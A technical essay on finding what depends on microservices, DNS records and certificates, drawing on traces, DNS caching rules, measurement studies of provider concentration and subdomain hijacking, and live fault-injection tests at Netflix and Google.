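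The estimates measure how often a machine uses a dependency, which can be very different from how much the machine needs it. In Sherlock's graph of clients opening files on a server, the labelled probabilities range from 0.3% to 9.9%. DNS queries are infrequent partly because machines save recent answers. If a DNS record with a 6% dependency were deleted, the other 94% of requests would therefore succeed only until the saved answers expired.

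Frequencies also give wrong estimates when either of two servers can handle a request. If each handles half the requests, treating them as two independent dependencies of strength 0.5 implies that a request has a 25% chance of succeeding when both are down. Bahl and colleagues therefore added separate rules for shared workloads and for backup servers, but a person or a script has to specify where each rule applies.

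Sherlock also traces the network path between machines and adds the routers and links to its graph. A request trace normally leaves these out. The field trial was fairly small. The researchers monitored 40 servers for three weeks and installed their software on 23 of about 1,500 clients.

Packet timing is harder to use in newer systems. Thalheim, Rodrigues and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sieve* that many services may share one machine that translates their network addresses, which can make it difficult to tell which service sent a packet. In *NSDMiner*, a thesis on automatic dependency discovery, Natarajan criticizes earlier techniques for either being too complex to tune or producing too many false positives.

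A program can find a call in source code even if the call never happens during the recording. Abdelfattah and Cerny (2023), in *The Microservice Dependency Matrix*, do this for train-ticket, a test application that imitates a railway booking site. Their software lists the addresses at which each service accepts requests and matches them, by path and parameters, to the requests in other services' code. It also looks for data structures with similar names and fields in different services. These similarities suggest where a programmer may need to make the same edit twice, but they don't show that one service would fail without the other.

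Yang and colleagues also used train-ticket, but they recorded simulated customers who logged in, searched for a ticket, reserved it and paid. Nearly 17.5 million spans yielded only 19 pairs of caller and called service, although the system has 25 services. Abdelfattah and Cerny found 30 such pairs starting from just three services, one of which handles rebooking. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have analysed different releases, but it suggests that recording a wider range of actions reveals more dependencies than repeating the same four.

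Reading code has gaps of its own. The prototype handles only Java programs written with one framework, which covers 42 of train-ticket's 47 services.

### Meta's graph

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) analyses two kinds of records. The first is logs from March 2021 to December 2022, which cover every deployed service and show which services communicated. The second is 6.5 million traces from a single day, which cover managing advertisements, fetching notifications and ranking items such as posts.

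On the last day of the logs, Meta had 18,500 active services running as more than 12 million copies. The paper reports 393,622 arrows in its detailed analysis but "over 180,000" in its summary of findings. Even the larger figure is about 0.1% of the possible arrows. The median service had four direct dependents, while the most heavily used had 14,084. That service is a vault that stores credentials for other services, so its role resembles that of the shop's Login.

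The graph changed constantly. Over the 22 months, 180,000 new service names appeared, an average of about 270 a day, and Meta retired 89.7% of them within the same period. Much of this turnover came from a platform that gives every machine-learning model it hosts a separate service name. Outside that platform and a scheduler for training jobs, Meta had 7,400 ordinary services, which were more stable. Of all the ordinary services seen during the study, 40% existed throughout, and 7.7% lasted less than a week. Even for these services, a graph from March 2021 would have been out of date by the end of the study, including many that no longer existed and missing many that had appeared since.

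What counts as one service also matters. Some of Meta's databases and platforms each appear in the records as a single service, even though they do work for many others. A graph search for the dependents of one table in such a database would also return the dependents of every other table.

Traces can omit the beginning of a request's path. Meta's tracing system, Canopy, lets engineers start recording at any service. The ranking traces start at the ranking service, so they leave out whatever called it. This is a serious omission when estimating a blast radius, because those callers depend on the ranking service.

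Traces can also lose the end of a path. Canopy stops following a branch when a service reaches its limit on trace data or has no tracing code, or when records get lost, and it puts a placeholder where the branch ends. In the ranking traces, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended at a placeholder, and the researchers couldn't identify any of these as databases. Most of the ranking traces were unaffected because their average depth was only 2.3, but the indirect dependencies are in the deeper parts, which are lost most often.

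If a branch ends early because a service sometimes hits its data limit, other traces will probably include the missing call, so the graph will still have the arrow. If a service has no tracing code, every trace will stop there, and collecting more traces won't help. Huye and colleagues report the losses by depth, so we can't tell from their figures what share of the arrows a graph built from traces would miss.

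Even complete traces of a few requests can be unrepresentative. Huye and colleagues compared the sets of endpoints (the named operations that a service offers) that each endpoint called across requests. In the advertising and notification traces, each caller used 28 different sets on average. Most callers used one set more than half the time, but on average only 27% of the endpoints a caller ever used appeared in most of its sets. The rest tended to be one-off additions. A short recording would capture the common set but miss many of these additions.

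Some recorded traces are internally inconsistent. The DOCC Lab, a Tufts University group that includes two of the Meta study's authors, found this problem in widely used datasets from Alibaba. Software that follows Alibaba's instructions produces traces of the wrong size and shape, without any warning. If the software instead discards the inconsistent traces, it accurately reconstructs only 58.32% of the 2021 traces and 86.42% of the 2022 traces. The group's method, Casper, uses redundant information in the datasets to raise these figures to 83.82% and 98.6%. Because Casper repairs the record of a call from other records of the same call, it can't restore calls that were never recorded.

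### Google's search for risky dependencies

Klein and Klein used recorded calls at Google Maps to look for services used by the public that depend on internal ones meant only for Google's own staff and systems. They call this a risky dependency, because the internal service may have no promised level of reliability.

For example, when a business owner changes the web address in a Google Maps listing, the change waits in a moderation queue and then goes to the Canonical Store, which holds the master copy of the data. The store sends the update to serving systems around the world that the public reads from. Google designed the store to accept many changes, and its engineers felt free to experiment with it because they thought no member of the public depended on it directly.

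The search has four steps:

1. List all the services that end users' requests rely on.
2. List all the services that Google did not design for that role.
3. Find the services that are on both lists.
4. Work out which dependencies engineers would have to remove to keep those services out of the path of users' requests.

For the first step, the engineers put an "originator" label in OpenTelemetry's Baggage, naming the service that started each chain of calls. They combined this label with each call's immediate caller and receiver, and kept only the chains that began at Google's public entry point. For the second step, people had to judge what each service was for. They asked, for instance, whether its data was suitable for the public, whether its owner knew public requests used it, and whether its reliability target was high enough.

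The originator label preserves information that a merged graph loses. Suppose a payment page and an internal reporting tool both call service D, and D calls service E only for reports. In the merged graph, a path runs from the payment page through D to E, even though payments never use E. The label shows that E's traffic comes only from reports.

In early 2022, the search found that Google Pay depended on the Canonical Store. Google Pay has a page where users look at past purchases, and it was fetching each merchant's name, location and website from an internal Maps service that relied on the store. The store's owners did not know about this dependency, so if they had listed the effects of a risky change from memory, they would have left out a major public product. The engineers moved Google Pay's requests to the serving systems. They also discovered that about 30 services across Search,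 Ads and Commerce depended on internal parts of Maps, and they moved most of these dependencies or made them optional.

An outage several years earlier had shown how much damage a dependency of this kind could do. A database in the moderation system slowed down, and requests to the system began to time out. The queue that was supposed to hold merchants' changes safely used the same database, so the slowdown unexpectedly left 12% of merchants unable to create a listing and 1% unable to edit one.

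The method can miss dependencies when the Baggage gets lost. Klein and Klein say that this happens most often when a service makes a call from a thread pool or when the work passes through a queue. The program that continues the work may not have the label that arrived with the original request, so a call made for a customer can look as if it began inside Google, and the first step will leave it out. There may therefore have been more than the 30 or so services that the method detected. Fourteen years earlier, Google had designed Dapper to carry trace identifiers across thread pools, but keeping the context of a request is evidently still difficult, even at a company with unusually uniform software.

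### Estimating the strength of a dependency

An arrow built from traces looks the same whether the dependency is hard or soft. Yang and colleagues designed AID to estimate the difference from the traces alone. In their example from Huawei Cloud, a service that creates virtual machines calls two others. One allocates storage, which every virtual machine needs, so when that service failed, the caller's performance worsened too. The caller could tolerate a failure of the other service.

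AID first finds all the pairs of caller and called service. It then divides time into one-minute intervals and calculates three figures for each service in each interval: the number of calls, the share that failed and the average duration. Next, it compares the two services' figures over time. Trouble in the called service takes a moment to reach the caller, so AID allows a delay of up to the longest time that the called service took to respond. It scales the three similarities to run from 0 to 1 across all pairs and averages them:

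intensity = (similarity of call counts + similarity of error rates + similarity of durations) / 3

The researchers tested this on a week of traces from Huawei Cloud, with 192 services and about 10 billion spans. Senior engineers labelled 75 dependencies that they knew well, marking 67 as strong (1) and eight as weak (0). AID's estimates were much closer to these labels than those from three standard measures of correlation. However, a method that ignored the traces would have done about as well, as shown in the last two rows of this table, which are calculated from the number of strong and weak labels.

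| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| AID | 0.175 | 0.304 |
| Best standard correlation | 0.450 | 0.454 |
| Answer 1 every time | 0.107 | 0.327 |
| Answer 0.893 every time | 0.191 | 0.309 |

The test included only eight weak dependencies, so it provides little evidence that AID can tell strong dependencies from weak ones. On train-ticket, where 18 of the 19 dependencies were strong, AID's mean absolute error was 0.344, while predicting 1 for every dependency would have given 0.053. The labels also record what people expected to happen, since nobody disabled the services to check.

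The approach itself is also open to doubt, because AID could easily give Storefront and Checkout a high score even though Storefront keeps working without Checkout. Both services are busy when the shop has many shoppers and quiet when it has few, so their call counts rise and fall together. Their error rates also look alike in a week when nothing fails. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also be inaccurate when a caller doesn't wait for a reply, because the delay is then hard to estimate.

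AID may still help engineers decide what to examine first. Huawei Cloud's engineers combine its scores with their own knowledge and have used it to find more than ten unnecessary dependencies of critical services.

### Shared items and failed calls

Some dependencies involve no call to another service. A server reads its TLS certificate from its own storage, so a trace of Checkout calling Login may contain nothing about the certificate the connection required. Two services on the same machine may never call each other, although both stop when the machine does. Dapper's spans identify the machines involved, so an engineer could list the traced services that ran on a particular machine, but merging the spans by service name discards that information.

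Most traces show what happens when calls succeed, but large systems have small failures all the time, and a span can record whether its call failed. Suppose the shop has a million traces of payments. The call to Login failed in 200 of them, and Checkout also failed in 180 of those. This would justify the 0.9 probability assumed in the earlier calculation.

The estimate would be less reliable for the deletion of the DNS record. In many of the 200 cases, Login was probably unavailable for only a moment, and Checkout may have recovered by trying again or by using a saved session. After the deletion, every retry would fail and the saved sessions would eventually run out, so the real probability could be much closer to 1. To find out, the shop's engineers would have to cause a longer failure on purpose.

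## Measurement: what depends on a DNS record or a certificate

DNS records and certificates often don't appear in traces, although nearly every encrypted request depends on both. However, public standards specify how clients should behave when either is missing, so an engineer can estimate which clients will fail and at what minute. Anyone can also query much of the DNS, so researchers can count the dependencies of hundreds of thousands of websites from outside.

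### What each type of record supports

Each domain has authoritative name servers, which hold its records and give the official answers about them. Most programs send their lookups to a resolver instead of contacting these servers themselves. The resolver is a server that finds the answer and keeps a copy for the next program that needs it.

The damage from a deletion depends on the type of record:

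| Record | What it holds | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| A or AAAA | A numerical address for a name | New connections to the name fail |
| CNAME | An alias, giving another name to look up instead | The alias fails, but its target still works |
| NS, in the parent domain | The name servers for everything below a point (a delegation) | Every name below that point fails |
| MX | The servers that accept the domain's mail | Incoming mail is late or bounces |
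| TXT, for verification | A code proving control of the domain | Often nothing until an outside company checks again |
| TXT, for mail authentication | Rules and keys for recognising genuine mail | Genuine mail may land in spam, or forgeries may get through |
| DS | A fingerprint of the key that signs the domain's records | Names still work, without protection against forged answers |

Deleting an address record can send a client to the wrong machine instead of causing a DNS error. If the shop has a wildcard record, *.example.com, which applies to any name without records of its own, deleting the only record at auth.example.com sends Login to the wildcard's address. Login then probably reports a certificate error, which doesn't show that a DNS record is missing.

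An alias also breaks if someone deletes its target. *Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)* (Andrews, 1998), the internet standard for storing negative answers, shows that the resolver then gets a reply containing the intact alias and a code meaning that the target does not exist. An engineer who checks only whether the alias is still there will find nothing wrong. It is harder for the target's owner to find the affected aliases, because the DNS has no index of the aliases that point to a name, and some may belong to other companies.

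An hour without an MX record may delay a domain's mail but seldom causes messages to be lost. Sending servers try the domain's ordinary IP address instead, and if nothing there accepts mail connections, they usually keep retrying for several days.

The effects of deleting a TXT record can be slow to appear or hard to see. A certificate issuer may look for a TXT record before each renewal, so deleting the record does no harm until the next renewal fails, perhaps months later. If the shop deletes the public key that receiving servers use to check its mail signatures, its receipts may land in spam folders while all its own services look healthy. Deleting its DMARC record, which specifies what receivers should do with mail that fails the checks, breaks nothing, but it makes the shop's address easier to forge.

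The DS record belongs to DNSSEC, a system of signatures that lets resolvers detect forged answers. If an engineer deletes the record, resolvers treat the domain as unsigned and lookups continue. But removing the signatures while the DS record is still in place causes resolvers that check signatures to reject every answer from the domain. An engineer turning off DNSSEC should therefore delete the DS record, wait for cached copies to expire, and only then remove the signatures.

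### An hour without the record

Suppose auth.example.com has one address record with a time to live (TTL) of 3,600 seconds, so a resolver can reuse its copy for up to an hour. An engineer deletes the record at 12:00 and restores it at 13:00. Between those times, any resolver that looks up the name receives a "no such name" answer and stores that answer for 900 seconds.

Every resolver in this table except D is busy enough to look up the name again as soon as its stored answer expires. D has no stored answer and no users asking for the name until 13:01.

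| Resolver | Fetched the record at | Its users fail from | They recover at | Length of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11:05 | 12:05 | 13:05 | 60 minutes |
| B | 11:25 | 12:25 | 13:10 | 45 minutes |
| C | 11:59 | 12:59 | 13:14 | 15 minutes |
| D | 13:01 | Never | – | None |

Resolver B's copy expires at 12:25. The resolver then stores negative answers at 12:25, 12:40 and 12:55, and the last of these keeps its users from seeing the restored record until 13:10. Resolver C's users see failures for one minute before the repair and 14 minutes after it. The last failures end just before 13:15.

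If busy resolvers fetched their copies at times spread evenly over the previous hour, the share whose users' lookups fail t minutes after the deletion is t/60. This is 8% at 12:05, so a quick test after the deletion would probably pass. The share reaches half at 12:30 and nearly 100% at 13:00, when the record is restored. On average, lookups by a resolver's users fail for 30 minutes before the repair and 7.5 minutes after it, a total of 37.5 minutes, although the record was missing for 60.

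The rules in Andrews's standard support this timeline. A resolver that stores any answers must also store negative ones. The time limit for a negative answer comes from the domain's SOA record, which holds the domain's general settings. It is the smaller of that record's "minimum" field and its own TTL, and both are separate from the TTL of the deleted record. If an engineer lowers the deleted record's TTL to 60 seconds well before the change but leaves both SOA values at 3,600, a mistaken deletion can be noticed quickly but takes much longer to undo. Restoring the record at 12:05 would still leave the users of almost every busy resolver without it until about 13:00.

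The standard also distinguishes two negative answers. "No such name" covers every record type at the name, so adding a different type as an emergency fix won't help until the stored answer expires. If auth.example.com also has a TXT record, deleting the address record instead produces a "no data" answer, which covers only the requested type, so a newly added AAAA record could work immediately.

A broken name server causes a different pattern of failures from a deleted record. Andrews lets resolvers cache a server failure for at most five minutes, and some resolvers keep using an expired copy of a record when they can't reach the authoritative servers. They generally won't do this after the record is deleted, because "no such name" is a valid answer.

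Login may start failing at a different time from its resolver's lookups. A program can keep its own copy of an address, or hold a connection open for days and fail only after a restart. Billing would fail only if its monthly run fell within the outage. Deleting a delegation can take even longer to cause failures. Resolvers may cache a .com delegation for two days, so an engineer who deletes one on Monday could still receive new failure reports on Wednesday.

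### Removing, expiring and revoking a certificate

A certificate has no TTL for clients to wait out. It has an expiry date, and its issuer, called a certificate authority, can revoke it earlier if, for example, someone steals the matching private key. Removing its file from a server has no effect on copies elsewhere. Suppose that one of these events happens to Login's certificate at 12:00 and an engineer finishes the repair at 13:00:

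| Event at 12:00 | Who fails, and when | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the file from one server | Usually nobody until the server reloads its files, then all new connections to it | Connections work once the server loads the restored file |
| The certificate expires | Every client that checks the date, on its next new connection to any server using the certificate | Each server works once it loads a replacement |
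| The issuer revokes the certificate | Only clients that check for revocation, once they receive the new status | A replacement certificate works immediately |

Deleting a DNS record can go unnoticed until a routine restart weeks later. A certificate expiry causes failures much more abruptly than a DNS deletion, because there are no cached copies to spread them over an hour. Connections that are already open normally continue, so a service that reconnects once a day may be the last to fail.

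Revocation affects different clients at different times. Some contact the issuer's status server using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), some download lists of revoked certificates, and many programs other than browsers don't check at all. With stapling, the website's server attaches a recent status report so that the visitor doesn't have to contact the issuer. Clients store these reports, so an error can continue to affect them after the issuer corrects it. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) describes a 2016 error in which the issuer GlobalSign wrongly reported valid certificates as revoked. Because of stored reports, the error affected websites for more than a week.

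### Certificates that several systems rely on

One certificate may list many names, and many machines may hold a copy. If the shop's certificate covers both auth.example.com and pay.example.com, a replacement that omits the second name breaks payments while Login keeps working. If ten servers share connections equally and one still has the expired certificate, about 10% of new connections will fail, and a monitoring check that makes one connection has a 90% chance of missing the problem.

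A client may also be stricter than the standards require. Some mobile apps use pinning to guard against fraudulent certificates from legitimate issuers: they accept only a particular certificate or public key. If the shop installs a valid replacement with a new key, browsers accept it but the app can't connect. Restoring the old certificate helps only until it expires. After that, each customer has to update the app before it works again, unless its developers included a spare key in advance.

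In mutual TLS, services use certificates to identify each other. When Checkout calls Login, each presents a certificate and checks the other's. If Checkout's certificate has expired, the call fails even if Login's is valid. Each service also depends on its own list of trusted issuers. If an engineer removes the company's private certificate authority from Login's list, Login will reject every service whose certificate was issued by that authority.

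Even a successful renewal can cause this kind of failure. Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, announced in 2025 that its default certificates would no longer support client authentication from February 2026. A service that used one to identify itself to its partners could therefore renew on time, receive a valid certificate and still be rejected.

### Public logs and shorter lifetimes

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs to which issuers submit the certificates they create. Major browsers require proof of submission for certificates from publicly trusted issuers, so the logs are a nearly complete list of the certificates that work on the public web. Anyone can search the logs for a domain such as example.com and see each certificate's names, issuer and validity dates. This is a good way to find a certificate that another team ordered and forgot.

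A log entry doesn't show whether anyone installed the certificate, how many machines have it, or which clients rely on it. A wildcard certificate for *.example.com doesn't list the individual names it is used for. Private authorities normally don't submit certificates to the public logs, so the certificates that Checkout and Login use to identify each other would probably be absent. The logs can supply some of the components in the shop's dependency graph, but none of the arrows leading to them.

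Certificate replacements are becoming more frequent. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers agree on rules for public certificates, voted in April 2025 to shorten their maximum lifetime in three steps. The last column of the table below shows the minimum number of replacements a year for a company with 500 certificates, calculated as 500 × 365 divided by the lifetime in days.

| Issue date | Maximum lifetime | Replacements a year |
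|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 459 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 913 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 1,825 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 3,883 |

The true numbers will be higher, because operators usually renew before the last day. The same vote shortened the time an issuer can reuse a check that the applicant controls the domain. From March 2029, the limit will be ten days. Nearly every renewal will then need a new check, so a missing verification record will cause problems much sooner than it does today.

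Replacing certificates more often creates more chances to omit a name or forget a machine. It also exposes these mistakes sooner, because a forgotten copy expires within 47 days instead of 13 months. The extra work practically forces companies to automate renewal, and every certificate renewed this way then depends on the automation. These limits don't apply to private authorities, whose certificates may last ten years. By then, everyone who remembers installing them may have left the company.

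### How many servers can affect one name

In a 2005 security study, *Perils of Transitive Trust in the Domain Name System*, Ramasubramanian and Sirer made the first large count of indirect DNS dependencies. They collected 593,160 website names from two web directories, looked up each one, and recorded the chain of name servers that could take part in answering, as it stood on 22 July 2004.

These chains form because a name server has its own domain name, which a resolver may have to look up. Cornell University's domain used a name server at the University of Rochester. Rochester's domain used one at Wisconsin, and Wisconsin's used one at Michigan. Cornell had chosen to trust Rochester, but through this chain it also depended on Michigan, which it had not chosen to trust.

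A domain name depended on an average of 46 servers, with a median of 26, not counting the DNS root servers. Its owner had directly chosen an average of only 2.2 of them. The 500 most popular websites depended on more servers, 69 on average, partly because administrators often used distant name servers to protect against network failures.

Glue records can shorten some of these chains of indirect dependencies, but they can't eliminate all of them. Glue is an address that a parent domain supplies along with a name server's name, which can save the resolver a separate lookup. A parent generally supplies addresses only for servers within its own part of the DNS, so some indirect dependencies remain. *Perils of Transitive Trust, followup* (Arends, 2006), a message to a mailing list for DNS operators, quotes Sirer's reply to critics who argued that glue removes these dependencies, which he called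 a "dangerous myth".

The figure of 46 is misleading for a different reason when it is used to estimate a deletion's blast radius. Ramasubramanian and Sirer were studying hijacking, in which an attacker who controls any one of the servers can misdirect some lookups. They note that a single lookup doesn't involve all the servers. Many are alternatives to each other, so if the Michigan server had disappeared, resolvers could still have found Cornell by other routes.

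A more useful number for failures, from the same study, is the size of the smallest group of servers an attacker would need to control to misdirect every lookup of a name. The average was 2.5 servers. Every route to the name passes through a server in that group, so if the whole group failed at once, the name would stop resolving as cached answers expired.

Such chains still exist. *Analysis of DNS Dependencies and their Security Implications in Australia* (2024) maps the DNS providers of Australian government websites and gives the example of a site in Victoria that uses Optus, a telecoms company, which itself depends on Akamai.

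### How many websites one company can affect

Kashaf and colleagues counted dependencies on companies rather than on individual servers. They started with the 100,000 most popular websites in the January 2020 Alexa ranking and looked for outside providers of DNS, certificate revocation checks, and content delivery networks (CDNs), which serve copies of pages and images from machines close to users.

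For each website, their software did the following:

1. It looked up the site's name servers.
2. It loaded the home page in an automated browser and followed the aliases of the site's own images and other files to find any CDN.
3. It read the certificate to find the issuer's revocation servers, and checked whether the site used stapling.
4. It looked up the DNS providers of those CDNs and issuers, and the CDNs that the issuers used, to find indirect dependencies.

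The software also had to identify which providers were outside companies. The name servers for youtube.com are under google.com, so comparing domain names alone would wrongly count Google as an outside company. The software therefore also compared the names in each site's certificate and the details in SOA records. In a manual check of 100 random websites, this combination classified every name server correctly, while SOA records alone were right 56% of the time. The study excluded the 18% of websites that had a name server the software couldn't classify.

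A website counted as critically dependent on a provider if it had no alternative for that service or, for revocation checks, didn't use stapling. By this definition, 89% of the websites were critically dependent on at least one outside provider. For DNS alone, the figure was 85%, compared with 28% among the 100 most popular websites, which can better afford a second provider or their own servers.

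Indirect dependencies made some companies far more important than their customer lists would suggest. This table shows the share of websites critically dependent on each, before and after counting the dependencies of certificate issuers:

| Provider | Direct only | Direct and indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Top three DNS providers | 40% | 72% |
| Top three CDNs | 18% | 56% |
| DNSMadeEasy, a DNS provider | 1% | 25% |

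DNSMadeEasy had few direct customers in the ranking, but one was DigiCert, the largest certificate issuer. If DNSMadeEasy failed, browsers could not find DigiCert's revocation servers.

Browsers have commonly continued to load a page when they get no answer about revocation, so 25% of websites would not necessarily go down. For many visitors, the revocation server is a soft dependency. Kashaf and colleagues mention this behaviour as a weakness of revocation checking but count the dependency as hard. The 72% is therefore closer to a measure of reachability than to a forecast of failures. A wrong answer is more dangerous than no answer because a browser that receives the status "revoked" refuses to connect, as GlobalSign's error showed.

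The figures are also old. Let's Encrypt, the second-largest issuer in the study, shut down its OCSP servers in August 2025, and major browsers now rely more on revocation lists that their makers distribute. These changes remove many of the dependency chains counted in the 72%. The direct DNS figure of 40% is less affected, although cached answers would delay the failures, and some resolvers would keep using them after they expire.

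Other limits make the figures too low. The researchers measured from one place on the US East Coast, examined only home pages, and couldn't see dependencies inside a company.

A smaller part of the study shows why it helps to know about fallbacks. Of 23 smart-home companies, 21 used outside DNS providers and only one had a second provider. But 13 of the 21 had products that could keep working locally, so eight were critically dependent on their DNS provider.

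The study also compared 2016 with 2020 to see whether websites had reacted to an attack on the DNS provider Dyn that made many of them unreachable. Few had, and the share critically dependent on an outside DNS provider rose by 4.7 percentage points. Concentration increased even more sharply, with 54 DNS providers serving 80% of the websites in 2020, down from 2,705 in 2016.

*Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) found that Cloudflare and Amazon together handled both DNS and web hosting for over 30% of popular domains. *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth et al., 2025) used data from May 2023 to study the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries. Cloudflare was the largest host in every country except Japan, where Amazon was. The largest provider's share ranged from 60% of popular websites in Thailand to 29% in the United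 States and 14% in Iran, so a global average is a poor guide to how one company's failure would affect a particular country.

Habib and colleagues repeated their lookups from probes around the world, and the resulting hosting concentration scores correlated at 0.96 with those measured from Stanford. This suggests that a single location is adequate for comparing hosting concentration between countries. It may be less adequate for finding which machine serves a particular user. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) examines how the choice of VPN changes what researchers infer about web infrastructure.

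These newer studies measure providers' market shares. They don't recalculate how many websites would lose service through the chain from website to certificate issuer to DNS provider, so they can't be used to update the 72% figure.

### Records that outlive what they point to

Deleting a DNS record too early breaks its dependents, but leaving it too long can let a stranger serve pages under its name. Suppose the shop runs a promotion on a cloud platform and makes promo.example.com an alias for shop-promo.cloud.example, a name the shop chose when it set up the page. After the promotion, an engineer deletes the cloud resource but forgets the alias. The platform makes the name shop-promo available again, a stranger registers it, and visitors to promo.example.com now reach the stranger's page. The stranger can also obtain a valid certificate for promo.example.com, because they control the website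 at that name.

Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, measured how often this happens. In January 2020 they began monitoring about 1.5 million names that pointed to cloud platforms and belonged to large companies, governments, universities and popular websites, and the list grew to 3.1 million over three years. Each week, their software downloaded pages from these names and looked for suspicious changes, such as a sudden switch of language or thousands of new pages. The researchers inspected groups of similar changes by hand and turned the common features into signatures for finding more.

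The study found 20,904 hijacks. That is 0.7% of the final list, or 1.4% of the original one, so the rate was very roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of names a year. The denominator includes names whose cloud resources were still in use, so the risk for a truly abandoned record must be higher. The method would also miss a hijacker whose pages matched no signature. A third of the hijacks lasted more than 65 days, and the victims included 31% of the Fortune 500.

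About 75% of the abuse consisted of pages that exploited the victim's reputation to manipulate search rankings. The researchers found no hijacks through IP addresses, although an earlier study they cite had found more than 700,000 domains pointing to unused cloud addresses. Cloud platforms assign addresses at random from large pools, whereas an attacker can type in an abandoned name like shop-promo. An alias to a name that the customer chose therefore deserves more urgent attention than an address record.

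The safest sequence is to move any remaining clients elsewhere, delete the DNS record, wait at least as long as its TTL, and then release the cloud resource. Releasing the resource first lets a stranger claim it while the record, or a resolver's cached copy, still sends visitors there.

### What to check before deleting a record

The shop's engineers have four main ways to look for dependents of auth.example.com before they delete it:

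| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| DNS query logs | Recent lookups of the name | Rare lookups, and lookups that a resolver answers from its stored copy |
| Zone files (a domain's full list of records) | The shop's own aliases, mail records and delegations that use the name | Other companies' aliases, and all the programs that look up the name |
| Certificate inventory and public logs | Certificates that list the name, and sometimes the machines that hold them | Pinned apps, unrecorded copies, and most certificates from private authorities |
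| Configuration and code search | Programs that contain the name, including ones that rarely run | Names that a program assembles while running, and software outside the shop's control |

Query logs seem to offer the most direct evidence of what depends on a DNS record, but their value varies with where they are collected. Logs from an authoritative server normally show the resolver's address, not the address of the program behind it. If the record has a TTL of 3,600 seconds, a caching resolver need only query for it about 24 times a day, whether it serves one busy program or a thousand.

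Caching can hide Billing completely. Login looks up auth.example.com all the time, so the resolver it shares with Billing nearly always has a copy of the record. When Billing runs, the resolver answers from that copy without contacting the authoritative server, so even ten years of that server's logs might not show Billing. The resolver's logs would show the request and the machine that sent it, if the shop kept them for at least a month.

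Logs can also produce false alarms, since monitoring tools and internet scanners look up names that no service needs. A text search produces some too, but it is more likely than the logs to find Billing. For a certificate, the engineers should search for its fingerprint and public key as well as its names, because an app that pins the certificate may contain the fingerprint or key but not the names.

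Checking whether the machine behind a DNS name still responds does not show whether anything depends on that name, since a machine can respond even if nobody uses it. An engineer who relied on pings, which test whether a machine is reachable, would also conclude that some working websites were dead. Of the hijacked cloud names in Frieß and colleagues' data, 72% responded to a ping, while 89% returned a web page.

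The four checks together can't rule out an alias in another company's DNS or a name inside a supplier's software. The shop could learn more by briefly removing the record. It would first lower both the record's TTL and how long resolvers cache negative answers, so that any damage would end soon after the record came back.

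## Live tests: injected faults, planned outages and staged rollouts

Removing a DNS record for a minute to see what breaks is a live test. Large companies run such tests on whole services, usually to find out whether their fallbacks work, but the tests also check the dependency graph. If Storefront's pages still load while calls to Checkout fail, its dependency on Checkout is soft, at least for that kind of failure. If Account also fails, although the graph has no arrow from Account to Checkout, the test has revealed a hidden dependency.

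### One experiment, step by step

Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe a platform that Netflix built for fault injection. Their example is the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching a video. Netflix's engineers expected this to be a soft dependency, since viewers who lose their place should still be able to watch. The test goes like this:

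1. An engineer chooses what to fail (calls to the bookmarks service) and which caller to observe (a service named API, which runs on 180 servers in the example).
2. The platform starts two small copies of API with two servers each, one for a test group and one for a control group.
3. The program that receives all requests from users' devices randomly puts 1% of users in each group. It labels their requests so that they go to the right copy of API.
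4. In the test group, the label also makes every call to the bookmarks service return an error. The service itself keeps running, so other users still have their bookmarks.
5. The platform counts successful and failed video starts in both groups, with a delay of only seconds, and stops the experiment early if the test group does much worse.
6. Afterwards, a statistical program compares the groups' video starts and the two copies' error rates, response times and processor use.

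The control group is needed because viewing rises and falls during the day, and a new two-server copy of API may behave differently from the full-size original. Netflix runs experiments only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are at work to deal with problems. Experiments running at the same time can together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of its three regions.

A small test group limits how many customers a fault affects, but it makes moderate damage hard to detect. Suppose the shop has 20,000 visitors an hour, of whom 5% pay, and a fault stops a third of payments. With 1% of visitors in each group, an hour would bring about ten payments in the control group and seven in the test group, a difference that chance could easily produce. After 24 hours the totals would be about 240 and 160, which is convincing, but by then the shop would have lost 80 sales.

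Netflix had this problem with uncommon devices. A fault that affects only one brand of television hardly changes the total number of video starts. Error counts are more sensitive, but a single device that fails repeatedly can set off a false alarm, so the engineers had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment.

### What Netflix's experiments found

The experiments revealed several badly chosen timeouts and some services that were more important to the business than their owners had intended. In one test, the platform added about 900 milliseconds to a call. Netflix's software handles such calls with a pool of ten threads by default. If every call takes 0.9 seconds, ten threads can complete only about 11 calls a second, and the caller has to use its fallback for the rest. A slow dependency can therefore do much the same damage as a failed one, which a label of "hard"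 or "soft" doesn't convey.

Basiri and colleagues don't report how many experiments they ran or how often the result differed from the expected one, so their work can't show how often such labels are wrong.

At first, each team had to set up its own experiments, and few did. The platform's engineers then wrote Monocle, which collects dependencies from traces, performance measurements and the settings of running servers. It prioritizes those that many requests use, and it won't run a failure experiment if the caller has no fallback or if somebody has recorded that the failure harms customers. These rules are sensible, but they mean the automatic experiments mostly check dependencies that already look soft. If somebody wrongly recorded that a failure harms customers, these experiments would never correct the mistake.

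They would also miss Billing, because the platform labels requests as they arrive from users' devices, and a scheduled job doesn't start with such a request.

### Planned outages of Chubby

Google has tested dependencies on its Chubby service by turning it off for everyone. Chubby lets programs on many machines agree on matters such as which of them is in charge. It failed so rarely that other teams wrote software that couldn't work without it. Bernstein explains in *Why Google Crashes their own Service* that the engineers who ran Chubby couldn't rewrite other teams' code, so they started causing outages whenever Chubby had been much more reliable than its target.

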